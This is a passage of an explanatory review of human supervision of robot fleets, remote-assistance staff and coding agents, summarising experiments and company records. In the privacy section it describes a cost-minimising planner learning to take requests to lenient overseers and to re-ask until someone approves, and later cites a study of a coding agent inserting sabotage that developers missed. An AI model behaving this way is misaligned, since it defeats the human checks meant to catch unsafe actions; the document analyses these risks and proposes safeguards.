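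Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation rules that give every robot a priority score. When a supervisor becomes free, she goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping and stays for a minimum time to avoid frequent switching. Hoque and colleagues' rule puts stuck robots first, then those with the most uncertainty in their software's choice of action, then those most likely to get stuck. For an initial period, it leaves stuck robots waiting because an untrained fleet learns more from demonstrations than from resets.

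The simulations had 100 robots and 10 supervisors, all of them programs. The new rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, but it didn't always train the best robots. When the task was turning a cube in a robot hand, robots trained under random allocation later completed about 7,360 tasks without further teaching, compared with 6,030 under the new rule.

In one trial, two members of the research team remotely supervised four real robot arms pushing small cubes to target positions. The new rule came out slightly ahead, and Hoque and colleagues attribute the small margin to inconsistency in human choices. Fleet-DAgger assumes that all supervisors follow one policy. Each robot could push its cube in four ways, and the rule treated a robot as uncertain if its network gave several of them similar probabilities. But a person may pick any of several equally good pushes, and a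 network trained on those choices can then look uncertain even though the robot doesn't need help.

Disagreement between supervisors could lead a fleet to request more help. For example, if one supervisor steers left round a parked van and another steers right, the fleet may request more help at the van. Each answer adds to the conflicting data, so more supervision wouldn't necessarily settle which way to go.

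### When both supervisors are right

An ordinary imitation network predicts a single action for each situation. If half its training examples go left around a van and half go right, the prediction with the smallest average error can be straight ahead, into the van. Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning (*IIFL*; Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem and lets each supervisor have a different policy.

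Their model takes a situation and a possible action and returns a number called the energy. The lower the energy, the more probable the action:

P(action | situation) is proportional to e^(−energy)

Left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy, so the robot picks one good route instead of averaging them. To measure uncertainty, the method trains two such models and compares their whole probability distributions:

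divergence = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions drawn from model 1 + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions drawn from model 2

E₁ and E₂ are the energies that the two models give the same action. If both models have learned that left and right are both good actions, the divergence is small and the robot doesn't request help. In an unfamiliar situation the models will probably differ, so the robot requests help.

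In a simple maze with two equally good routes, ordinary imitation failed in all 100 trials because the robot got stuck at the fork. Energy-based imitation without live help also failed every time, because a simulated wind pushed the robot into places the examples didn't cover. The full method, which combines energy-based imitation with live help, succeeded every time.

A harder simulation had ten supervisor programs in four groups, and each group gripped a cube by a different face before stacking it. The energy-based method completed 26.7 stacks on average, compared with 7 for ordinary interactive fleet learning. Datta and colleagues say this gap corresponds to how much the supervisors' demonstrations differed. That claim is too strong, because energy-based models matched or beat ordinary ones on most measures even when all the supervisors followed one policy. The robots' policy was also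 frozen during this test, so they weren't learning from contradictory corrections over time.

The physical trial used four robot arms and two people, with an obstacle in the middle of each workspace. When both routes around it were equally long, one person always pushed the cube clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

| Method | Completed pushes | Manual resets | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
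| Ordinary imitation, resets only | 2.0 | 51.0 | – |
| Energy-based imitation, resets only | 20.3 | 35.3 | – |
| Ordinary interactive fleet learning | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

The return on human effort was about 5.5 times that of ordinary interactive fleet learning (the paper's "4.5×" is the increase). But training took 18 times as long as with ordinary networks, and computing each action took 82 times as long.

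Datta and colleagues assume that every overseer is right or nearly right. Clockwise and anticlockwise movements both get the cube to its target, but "cross" and "stay" can't both be right for a robot at a road when a lorry is coming. A model trained on a careful overseer and a careless one could give both answers low energy and then pick either. The method also pools actions without recording which overseer chose them. It could represent a 70% approval rate as a mixture of yes and no, but a robot couldn't use it to work out whether overseer A or B was on duty.

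### Fleet learning in 2026

Newer fleet-learning systems rely less on copying people and start from large pretrained models that combine vision, language and action. Many of these models generate an action by gradually transforming random noise, so they too can produce several good actions for one situation. Ryan Hoque had suggested earlier, in the Robohub article, that a related technique, diffusion policies, could accommodate supervisors who differ.

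*SOP* (2026) describes a fleet that sends its experience to a central learner in the cloud and gets updated policies back. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train one policy on 16 two-armed robots, whose tasks included restocking groceries and making tea. The average success rate reached 95%. The system pooled data from the robots' own attempts and occasional human interventions. As the paper defines them, the records contain the situation, action, reward and next situation, but not who intervened.

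*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reduces the human role further. People first demonstrate the tasks and correct the robots, but afterward they only reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the robot's record from just before the end of the attempt and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data.

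Supervisors who would have packed the phone differently no longer give the fleet conflicting corrections, but they can still disagree about the result. An operator who approves a badly packed phone adds it to the examples that all 96 robots may imitate. The paper's success and failure criteria for its tasks are a simple shared standard for feedback. A yes-or-no judgement of a finished package is probably easier to standardize than a judgement about how to move a robot's arm.

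These methods improve how well a robot does a task, but they don't determine when it may act without permission, so they don't replace competence-aware systems. Work on how people and fleets should interact is less advanced than the learning methods. *HECTOR* (2026) describes protocols for large mixed fleets in changing conditions as largely unexplored. In *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, Mattson (2026) presents a method in which one person teaches a team by demonstrating to one robot at a time, but it still relies on consistent demonstrations.

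### Why model the differences at all?

If a company instead made its overseers respond alike, it would remove some differences that are correct. An expert should take the robot over the ice and an apprentice shouldn't, so a rule that made them behave alike would either waste the expert's skill or lead the apprentice to put the robot in the water.

Modelling also works with the staff a company already has. In the opening calculation, the roster saves 1.2 per task without anyone changing how they answer. Training may bring A and B closer together, but people will still get tired, connections will fail, and new operators will join. A system has to cope with the resulting differences, which an average hides.

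Separate profiles also preserve useful disagreement. If three operators approve a detour and the fourth always refuses it, the company can ask her why, and she may be the only one who has noticed a high kerb on the route. Pooled records would show only that the team approves the detour 75% of the time. If overseers disagree because their values differ, there may be no single right answer to train them towards.

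The argument fails if B is wrong about what the robot can do. In that case, modelling her refusals gives an average cost of 2.8, while correcting her mistake would lower it to 1.6. Her profile predicts that she will refuse but doesn't show whether she should, so someone has to compare her answers with the robot's abilities to find out which remedy she needs.

### Data, privacy and lenient overseers

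Modeling each operator separately requires more data than pooling the team. To estimate an approval rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a system needs about 81 answers. For 50 kinds of request, that is about 4,050 answers if it pools the team and 16,200 if it models four operators separately. Distinguishing fresh operators from tired ones doubles the latter to 32,400. A sensible compromise is to start each new operator's profile at the team's average and adjust it gradually as she answers. But her estimated approval rates for rare requests, which are often the dangerous ones, will stay close to the average for a long time.

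Some of that data is personal. Mahmud and colleagues cite earlier work that estimates an operator's mental availability from live video. The method of Costen and colleagues needs no camera or other sensor near the operator, but it still continuously estimates the operator's tiredness or skill. If managers can see that estimate, operators may start giving answers that make them look good, which would make their feedback less useful.

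The most serious risk is that a system learns to take its requests to lenient overseers. A planner that minimizes cost will prefer whoever approves most, and the contextual model lets it plan around which operator it is likely to meet. In the opening calculation, a robot on B's shift could hand its task over at a cost of 4, or wait and ask A at a cost of 1.6. It would wait whenever the delay added less than 2.4. Waiting is sensible if B is too strict, but if A approves without looking, the robot has learned to avoid B, the only person who checks. The simulations of Mahmud and colleagues don't test for this.

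Repeated requests make the problem worse. Suppose each of four overseers would independently refuse a particular unsafe action 80% of the time. If the robot asks only one of them, the action is approved 20% of the time. If it can keep asking until someone approves, the action is approved 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. A company can prevent this by assigning requests at random, so that the robot can't choose who answers, and by making a refusal binding on the next overseer unless the situation has changed.

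## Experiments on one person supervising several machines

Most of the supervisors in the fleet simulations were programs. Unlike those programs, people have to interrupt their work on one robot's problem to deal with another's, and they trust one robot less after a different one fails. Experimenters have measured some of the effects on how people respond.

### How many machines one person can handle

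Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The usual estimate of how many similar machines one person can handle is the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can go 60 seconds without help and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's time. During those 60 seconds the operator can help four other robots, so the fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5.

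The real number is lower, partly because several robots can need help at once. Suppose both times vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions, a standard assumption in queueing theory). With five robots, an average of about 3.2 would be working, 0.8 would be getting help and one would be waiting. The average request would wait almost 19 seconds before the operator started on it. If requests never overlapped, four robots would be working and none would wait.

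The operator also has to work out what each robot is doing when she turns to it. If that takes 5 seconds, each interaction takes 20 seconds and the fan-out drops to 4. If it takes 15 seconds, the fan-out drops to 3.

Fan-out doesn't measure the quality of an operator's answers. An operator who glances at each request for 7.5 seconds and approves it has a fan-out of 9, so she looks nearly twice as productive as a careful colleague. A company that sets staffing by fan-out may therefore reward hasty approval. When the queue is long, a careful operator may start rushing too, so the same request could get a different answer at a busy time than at a quiet one.

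### Eight robots and one operator

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) measured what happens as one person controls more robots. Sixteen people each ran simulated search missions with two, four, six and eight robots. In each mission, the operator had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from an unmapped building, and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end. The operator chose the robots' destinations and corrected their routes. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for searching a camera image.

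Scores were highest with four to six robots. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost kept rising with team size.

Operators did worse with eight robots than with six. They could have avoided this by leaving two robots outside, but only three operators did. The average operator sent more than six robots into the building in the first minute, and many spent the last minute ordering robots out before they had picked anything up. A robot could be told to go in and soon afterwards to come out empty-handed, though nothing about the robot had changed, and software that learned from these orders would record both.

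Crandall and colleagues then tried to direct people's attention. They built a model from the first study's data and used it to compute which robots an operator should help first in each minute of the mission. According to the model, operators with eight robots would gain nearly three points by following this order. Twelve new participants tried it in three versions:

| Mode | Who chose the next robot | Choices that matched the model's |
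|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator | About 50% |
| Guided | The operator, with recommended robots highlighted | About 60% |
| Auto | The computer | Over 95% |

Random choices would have matched about 30% of the time.

The gain didn't appear, as scores in the three modes did not differ significantly (p = 0.609) and the average was lowest in Auto mode. One reason is that an interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer in Auto than in Manual mode, since people who hadn't chosen a robot needed time to find out what it was doing. The model had assumed that interaction times would stay the same. The model's predictions were also sensitive to small changes. A computer upgrade between the studies had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15, and this was the main reason the first predictions failed.

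Fleet allocation rules that send a supervisor to the highest-priority robot may have the same problem. Even when a rule picks the right robot, the supervisor can lose time because she doesn't know why she was sent there. Highlighting recommendations avoids some of that delay, and eight of the twelve participants liked Guided mode best. But it didn't make them behave alike, because they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with a recommendation.

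In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues describe a NASA experiment in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In half the trials, a software assistant displayed a risk score and recommended what to do when a battery drained too fast or the weather worsened. The assistant made no significant difference to the pilots' performance or to their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust. With only ten pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a small or moderate effect.

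The differences between pilots are more relevant here. Their awareness scores ranged from 15 to 41 out of a possible 46, although they all had the same training and flew the same scenarios. The pilots rated themselves, so some of the spread may reflect differences in confidence. But if their understanding of events really differed that much, they would probably sometimes respond differently to the same event.

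### Several coding agents at once

A programmer supervising several coding agents has a similar job, except that the agents write far more than she can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for coding agents, against about 5.3 for an adult reader. At those speeds, she can read at most 11% to 16% of one agent's output as it appears, or 4% to 5% of the combined output of three agents writing continuously. Her approval then depends partly on which lines she happened to read.

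Long and colleagues first interviewed 14 developers who regularly run agents in parallel. Most ran two to four at once, most commonly three. They failed to notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and they lost track of which agent was working on which feature.

To help with this, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which has a planning screen, a log for each agent and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers at one company each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one with ordinary coding tools. Each app came with six tickets (written requests for a change), and the developers had 20 minutes per app. Half used ParallelPilot first.

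| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last two, which concern feedback. Developers noticed much more reliably when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel significantly better able to change what it did. In fan-out terms, ParallelPilot seems to have cut the time people spent finding the right agent and remembering its task, but to have helped much less with the judgement that came next. One developer who preferred the ordinary tools said that with ParallelPilot they ended up "not thinking as hard".

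Some of the 63% gain in speed may come from advice rather than from the software. Before using ParallelPilot, developers watched a five-minute video on how to run parallel agents well. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it. That suggests the advice was useful by itself, though applying it without the software would also have narrowed the measured gap.

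A bigger limitation is that nobody had to review code or merge it into the project. Programmers approve or refuse an agent's work at those points, so the experiment provides little evidence about how consistently they make those decisions. The developers also chose how many agents to run. To learn whether people judge four agents' work less carefully than one agent's, an experimenter would have to assign the number of agents at random and plant identical mistakes in their code.

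Even without that experiment, there is reason to expect that people would have little attention to spare for additional agents. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent they were working with. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

Agents can also make the queue longer by asking too many questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who can answer at most one question per period. In its example, two coding agents are paused, waiting for input from the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs the time zone that defines a business day. If an agent could have found its answer in material it already had, its question may delay one that only the person can answer. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on what the other agents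 need, and a single agent may not have that information.

Companies don't yet have a good figure for how many agents one person can oversee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively, and calls for research on how many agents an expert can supervise without excessive fatigue or too many errors. ParallelPilot's average peak of 3.25 agents is how many people chose to run over 20 minutes when nobody made them check the code, not how many they could supervise within those limits.

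### One faulty machine and its neighbours

An operator who sees robot 12 hit a bollard may start checking robot 14 more closely too. Psychologists call this system-wide trust, in which one unreliable machine lowers a person's trust in the others. With component-specific trust, a person judges each machine only by its own record.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments from the 1990s by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant with three automated subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, but participants' trust in the other two did not necessarily fall too, a pattern known as component-specific trust.

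Keller and Rice got a different result in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. Their 36 participants monitored two gauges while tracking a moving target, as if flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid that warned of faults, and the aids differed in reliability. A less reliable aid lowered people's trust in the better one. But with two gauges, the bad aid was half the system, so doubting the whole system wasn't unreasonable. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* The effect persisted even when only one aid in eight was unreliable, and false alarms spread more distrust than missed faults did.

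Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, had participants supervise four simulated drones that identified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants could see how well the drones were performing, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, even though those three were always right. They also checked the drones' identifications more often, took longer to check them and made more mistakes themselves.

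Extra checking takes attention, so a loss of trust can also reduce the number of machines a person can handle. If one bad robot leads an operator to spend 30 seconds instead of 15 on every request, the fan-out in the earlier example falls from 5 to 3.

Effect sizes are harder to determine. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. All of them then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. The failure accounted for 37% of the variation between people's average ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.37). In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car, in some cases with a faulty fuel warning light, and the fault accounted for 33% of the variation.

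These effects are large, but the averages include the device that failed. If trust had fallen by four points on the seven-point scale for the oxygen masks and not at all for the other devices, the average across all five would have dropped by 0.8. Rice and colleagues report that trust fell in the other devices too, but the 37% and 33% don't show by how much. The participants were also only saying how they would feel. Rice and colleagues found one predictor of who lost trust in the working devices, how negatively a person feels when automation fails, and it explained about a fifth of the variation in each survey. Two operators who watch the same crash may therefore become stricter by different amounts.

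People's behavior can also differ from the trust they report. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. In the second half, the reliability of the automation for one room dropped from 100% to 60%. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, while others had four, each with its own name and voice.

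| | One assistant | Four assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Trust changed for | All four rooms | The faulty room only |
| Use of the automation fell for | The faulty room only | The faulty room only |

Separate voices stopped the spread of distrust. Lopez and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which giving four drones different colours, shapes and sizes did not stop it, perhaps because people still saw them all as drones. But even with a single assistant, the students kept using the automation in the three rooms where it worked properly. If that held for robots, an operator might complain about the whole fleet and still approve the right requests. However, dimming lights is a low-risk task, and Walliser and colleagues found that people checked more when they had to tell friend from enemy.

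Distrust of AI may also spread between quite different systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites evidence that people generalize more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people. A programmer whose agent has just deleted the wrong file might therefore refuse a safe request from another company's agent, though neither source tested people supervising several agents.

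In most of these experiments, the machines were independent by design, so it was a mistake to blame the sound ones. A fleet with shared software is different. Suppose robots normally fail at a certain kerb 2% of the time, and robot 12 has just fallen off it. The cause may be a bent wheel on robot 12, or it may be a flaw in last night's update that raises every robot's failure rate there to 20%. If the operator thinks the two equally likely, she should expect robot 14 to fail 11% of the time, so it makes sense for her to refuse both robots until an engineer has looked. Blaming only robot 12 would be the mistake. To treat the machines consistently, overseers need to know what a failure in one implies about the rest, which most of them can't work out from a screen. (Whether training can supply that knowledge is a question for trials of training.)

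### When the standard moves

Even a person overseeing a single machine may respond differently to the same action at different times, because she compares it with how the machine usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that whether people training a learner gave positive or negative feedback for a decision depended partly on the learner's current policy.

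MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

advantage = expected result of taking this action now and then carrying on as usual − expected result of carrying on as usual

Suppose a slow but safe way of crossing a road has a value of 6. If the robot's usual crossings are bad, with an average value of 2, the slow crossing has an advantage of +4 and the overseer praises it. Some weeks later, the robot usually crosses quickly and safely, with an average value of 10. The same slow crossing now has an advantage of −4, and the overseer criticizes it.

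Many learning methods treat feedback as a fixed reward, the same each time the robot takes the action. A method that averages equal numbers of the two responses would give the slow crossing a value of 0. That value depends on when the robot happened to cross slowly and doesn't measure how good the crossing is.

The problem gets worse once the robot has learned the best behaviour. The robot now always takes the quick crossing, so that action's advantage is zero and the overseer has no reason to keep praising it. If the learning method treats feedback as a reward, the lack of praise makes the quick crossing seem to have lost its value. If the method also gives most weight to recent feedback, the robot may go back to the slow crossing, which last received a +4 early in training. The overseer, who has applied the same standard throughout, then criticizes the robot for getting worse, and it has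 to learn the quick crossing again.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, avoids this by treating each signal as an estimate of the advantage. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Without feedback, the policy doesn't change, so an overseer who has stopped praising good work does no harm. They show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve. But COACH relies on feedback tracking the advantage reasonably well, and a busy overseer's silence may not track it.

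Competence-aware systems don't treat feedback as a reward, but a standard that rises whenever the robots improve is also a problem for them, because their convergence theorem assumes that the probabilities of human responses stay fixed. In a fleet with two software versions, an operator could apply different standards at the same time. The operator might let an old robot cross slowly and override a new one that does exactly the same.

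An overseer's performance can also change, even within one session. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants each checked an AI agent's work on six tasks in two rounds. Some tasks had a blatant defect, some a silent one and some none. Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The experimenters randomized which set of tasks came first, so the second round didn't simply have easier tasks.

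Flawed work was roughly twice as likely to be fixed if it arrived later in the session. The true change could be much smaller or larger, since treating the rounds as separate samples gives a 95% range of about 2 to 46 percentage points. Practice may explain the improvement, or the blatant defects may have made people more suspicious. People who said they used agents more often outside the laboratory were no better at resolving defects.

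### Students in short tasks, staff on long shifts

These experiments have a major advantage over records from a real fleet because the experimenter controls the machines. Walliser and colleagues knew that three of their drones were always right, so any loss of trust in those three had to come from the participants.

But the people and the conditions were unlike those in a control room. Crandall and colleagues' missions lasted eight minutes, and their second group was made up of students and young researchers who had never seen the task. Lopez and colleagues' students were 19 on average and took part for course credit. Fifteen of the 16 developers who tried ParallelPilot called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. The NASA pilots were experienced fliers, but they had only about an hour and a half of training on the control station.

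It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Someone who has watched the same robots for a year should need less time to see what one is doing, so her fan-out may be higher than a student's. She may also know that a bent wheel on robot 12 is irrelevant to robot 14. But a shift lasts hours, and people who approve hundreds of reasonable requests may develop habits that can't form in an eight-minute mission.

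Failures are also much rarer in real workplaces. The faulty room in the smart home failed 40% of the time, often enough for anyone to notice. Baemin's robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help, so they need it on only about one journey in 125. An operator who rarely sees a failure will struggle to work out which robot is at fault, and may overreact to a single crash or miss a slow decline.

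The stakes differ as well. One of Crandall and colleagues' participants decided to ignore the recommendations because the penalty for doing so wasn't severe. An operator with a robot stuck in the middle of a road would probably think harder before ignoring them.

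## Records of overseers at work

Records from working fleets cover the long shifts and real stakes that laboratory missions lack. But companies seldom give two people the same request, so it is hard to tell from the records whether two overseers would have agreed.

### Two safety drivers and one prototype

In their journal paper, Basich and colleagues compare overrides by two safety drivers of a self-driving prototype. The car either drove itself while the driver watched or handed over control completely. An override meant that the driver braked or accelerated while the car was driving itself. The analysis covers three override signals and eleven features of the situation that the car's planner used. A positive correlation means that the driver gave a signal more often when the feature was present or had a high value. These are some of the results, with the paper's numbering:

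| Feature and override signal | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, signal 2 | −0.146 | +0.255 |
| Feature 3, signal 2 | +0.267 | −0.197 |
| Feature 10, signal 1 | +0.108 | −0.237 |
| Feature 11, signal 3 | −0.168 | −0.549 |
| Feature 4, signal 1 | +0.375 | +0.384 |
| Feature 5, signal 1 | −0.379 | −0.372 |

The two drivers responded similarly to feature 5 on all three signals. With feature 1, however, one driver gave signal 2 less often and the other gave it more often. The full table has 33 such pairs of correlations, one from each driver, and 14 pairs have opposite signs. Most of those 14 include a correlation close to zero, and in only five are both correlations larger than 0.1 in absolute value.

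Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone. That is probably right, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of overrides, which their table doesn't report. If each driver's correlations came from 50 independent observations, the gap for feature 1 would only just be statistically significant, and one or two gaps that large would turn up by chance among 33 comparisons. With 500 observations per driver, chance would be a very poor explanation for that gap.

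The drivers may also have met different conditions. One of the scripted drivers in the paper's simulations takes over when the car tries to overtake in snow, or in rain at night. If a real driver with that habit worked only on summer mornings, his overrides would show no correlation with snow or darkness, and he would look like a different kind of overseer from a colleague with the same habit who worked winter nights.

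The paper also states that no correlation exceeds 0.4 in size, and treats this as a sign that the car's model lacked features the drivers were using. The table contradicts the text, since the second driver has correlations of −0.410 and −0.549. The argument mostly survives, because even the larger one accounts for only about 30% of the variation in that signal (0.549² ≈ 0.30). But weak correlations don't prove that a feature is missing. A driver who overrides only when it is both dark and wet may be perfectly consistent, yet neither darkness nor wetness alone will predict his overrides well. (The second driver's figures for features 7 and 8 are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying slip.)

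### What robotaxi agents decide

Remote assistance for driverless cars involves far more overseers, and the companies record nearly everything the overseers do. Waymo has 70 agents on duty at all times, who work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the company reports more than 400,000 paid trips a week. That leaves at most 106 seconds of agent time per trip. The real figure must be lower because agents spend some of their time waiting for requests, but Waymo keeps both its ratio of agents to vehicles and the frequency of requests confidential.

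The decisions vary widely. Waymo's agents may check whether a car is clean or empty, or suggest a path round an obstacle. They need a certificate for each type of request. A Motional agent may approve the car's plan or propose another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pickup area. Tesla's staff can nudge a car forward or back, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination. Aurora's specialists send guidance to driverless lorries in situations such as an unusual road closure.

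A single agreement figure for all this work would be misleading. Two agents will nearly always agree on whether a car is empty, but they may suggest different paths round an obstacle because several can be good. If four-fifths of requests are simple checks with 99% agreement and the rest are path suggestions with 70% agreement, the overall figure is a reassuring 93%, even though agents disagreed on 30% of path suggestions.

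Working conditions differ between companies too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's agents work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. These differences could affect how consistent an agent's answers are by the end of a shift. Each company could check this by comparing answers from early and late in a shift, but the letters contain no such comparison.

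The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the difference in transmission delay between Waymo's agents in the US and the Philippines as a safety risk. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to a US centre and 250 milliseconds to the Philippines, so two agents can see slightly different moments of the same scene. A vehicle at 35 mph travels about 1.6 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, but it travels 78 metres if an agent takes five seconds to read and answer a request. For advice to a stationary car, differences in how long agents take to answer probably matter much more than where they are. Transmission delay would matter more when Tesla's operators drive a car directly.

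### How companies check the answers

The companies describe their checks in some detail:

| Company | How it checks remote staff |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Records each session under the specialist's own ID and investigates errors |
| May Mobility | Records screens, watches live shifts and searches a database of each agent's interactions |
| Motional | Measures whether agents complete requests, and how fast they connect and resolve them |
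| Nuro | Logs, monitors and audits interactions |
| Tesla | Has senior staff audit random requests to see whether the operator acted correctly |
| Waymo | Measures correctness and handling time, and reviews a sample of events in monthly coaching |
| Zoox | Logs all input, audits performance and has supervisors watch in real time |

Tesla's audits come closest to a test of agreement between overseers. After an operator answers a request, a senior colleague judges whether the answer was right, so in effect two people judge the same case. But the colleague may know what the operator answered and what the car did next, which makes it easy to approve of a decision that turned out well.

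Audit results would give some information about how often agents agree. If a team lead reviews yes-or-no answers and finds that two agents are each right on 95% of the same requests, the two must agree on at least 90% of those requests, because each is wrong on only 5%. If they are wrong on exactly the same requests, they agree on all of them. None of the seven companies gives its audit results in its letter, and no fleet operator publishes an agreement figure.

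In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's assistance centres and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit covered training, safety processes and whether agents were advising cars rather than driving them, so a company could meet its requirements even if its agents gave different answers to the same question.

The measures themselves may also change how people answer. Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return. That should remove some careless agents, but it could also make the remaining ones quicker to pass hard requests on. Motional's two published measures are completion and speed, and an agent who approves every plan straight away would do well on both. (Motional also has supervisors on site, who may notice.)

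### Mistakes on the public record

Most public accounts of mistaken advice mention the overseer only because something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a detailed sequence for the Austin case, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed the bus. A fourth, travelling in the Waymo car's direction, overtook the waiting car and passed the bus before the agent answered. After the Waymo car set off, the driver behind it also passed the bus.

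The car's first decision was therefore correct, and the human's answer led it to a worse one. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but it accepted this answer. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave it. Traffic was passing the bus, which may have led the agent to think the signals were off. If so, a second agent could easily have made the same mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questions whether the agent held a US driving licence, as it does with Waymo's staff in the Philippines, but this agent worked in Michigan.

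The Austin school district has reported several other Waymo cars that passed stopped buses. Waymo recalled its software over the problem in late 2025. Most of the incidents happened after that fix, and the US road safety regulator NHTSA is now investigating whether it worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A count of these incidents includes both cars that decided for themselves and cars that followed a human agent's answer. Better software might prevent the cars' own mistakes, while preventing agents' mistakes may take a clearer question, a better camera view or a second opinion.

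The record of another Waymo incident shows no apparent mistake by the agent. The NTSB reports that after a car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, at up to 17 mph, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The child had minor injuries. The incident is a useful example of what agents do, but one response can't show whether another agent would have moved the car or left it where it stopped.

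Tesla's record covers remote operators driving cars directly rather than advising them. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* cites the website Electrek's count of Tesla's reports to NHTSA, in which five of 36 robotaxi incidents were collisions that came after a remote operator took control. One operator hit a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph while moving a car that had stopped between the SUV and a concrete mixer. Another drove over a kerb in Austin and into a metal fence at 8 mph.

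Five out of 36 is about 14%, but the operators' crash rate is unknown because Tesla doesn't disclose how often they take control. The five crashes could have come from 50 takeovers or 5,000. Operators drive only as a last resort, so they get the most awkward situations and might crash more often than the software even if they drove better.

The other letters add little. Of the seven companies, only Motional states outright that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility withhold details of such events as confidential, though both report crashes to NHTSA. Even complete crash records would leave out nearly all disagreement between overseers, because most inconsistent answers only delay a car or send it a different way.

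### Raters who compare answers from language models

Developers of language models can more easily see where raters disagree, since showing the same pair of answers to several raters costs little. They use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers as the raters would, and then train the language model to write answers that score well.

Some disagreement in feedback comes from how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared separate ratings of two answers with a direct ranking of the same pair. The ratings disagreed with the ranking in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI judges. The choice between ratings and rankings also strongly affected the trained models' evaluation results.

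That 60% measures disagreement between people's scores and their choices, not how often they contradict themselves when they see the same question twice. A rater may honestly give two answers five points each and still prefer one when she has to choose. AI judges had the same problem, so tiredness and boredom can't be the whole explanation. The finding suggests that in a fleet, an operator who scores each of a robot's actions out of ten may seem to hold different standards from a colleague who chooses between two proposed routes, even if they would make the same decisions.

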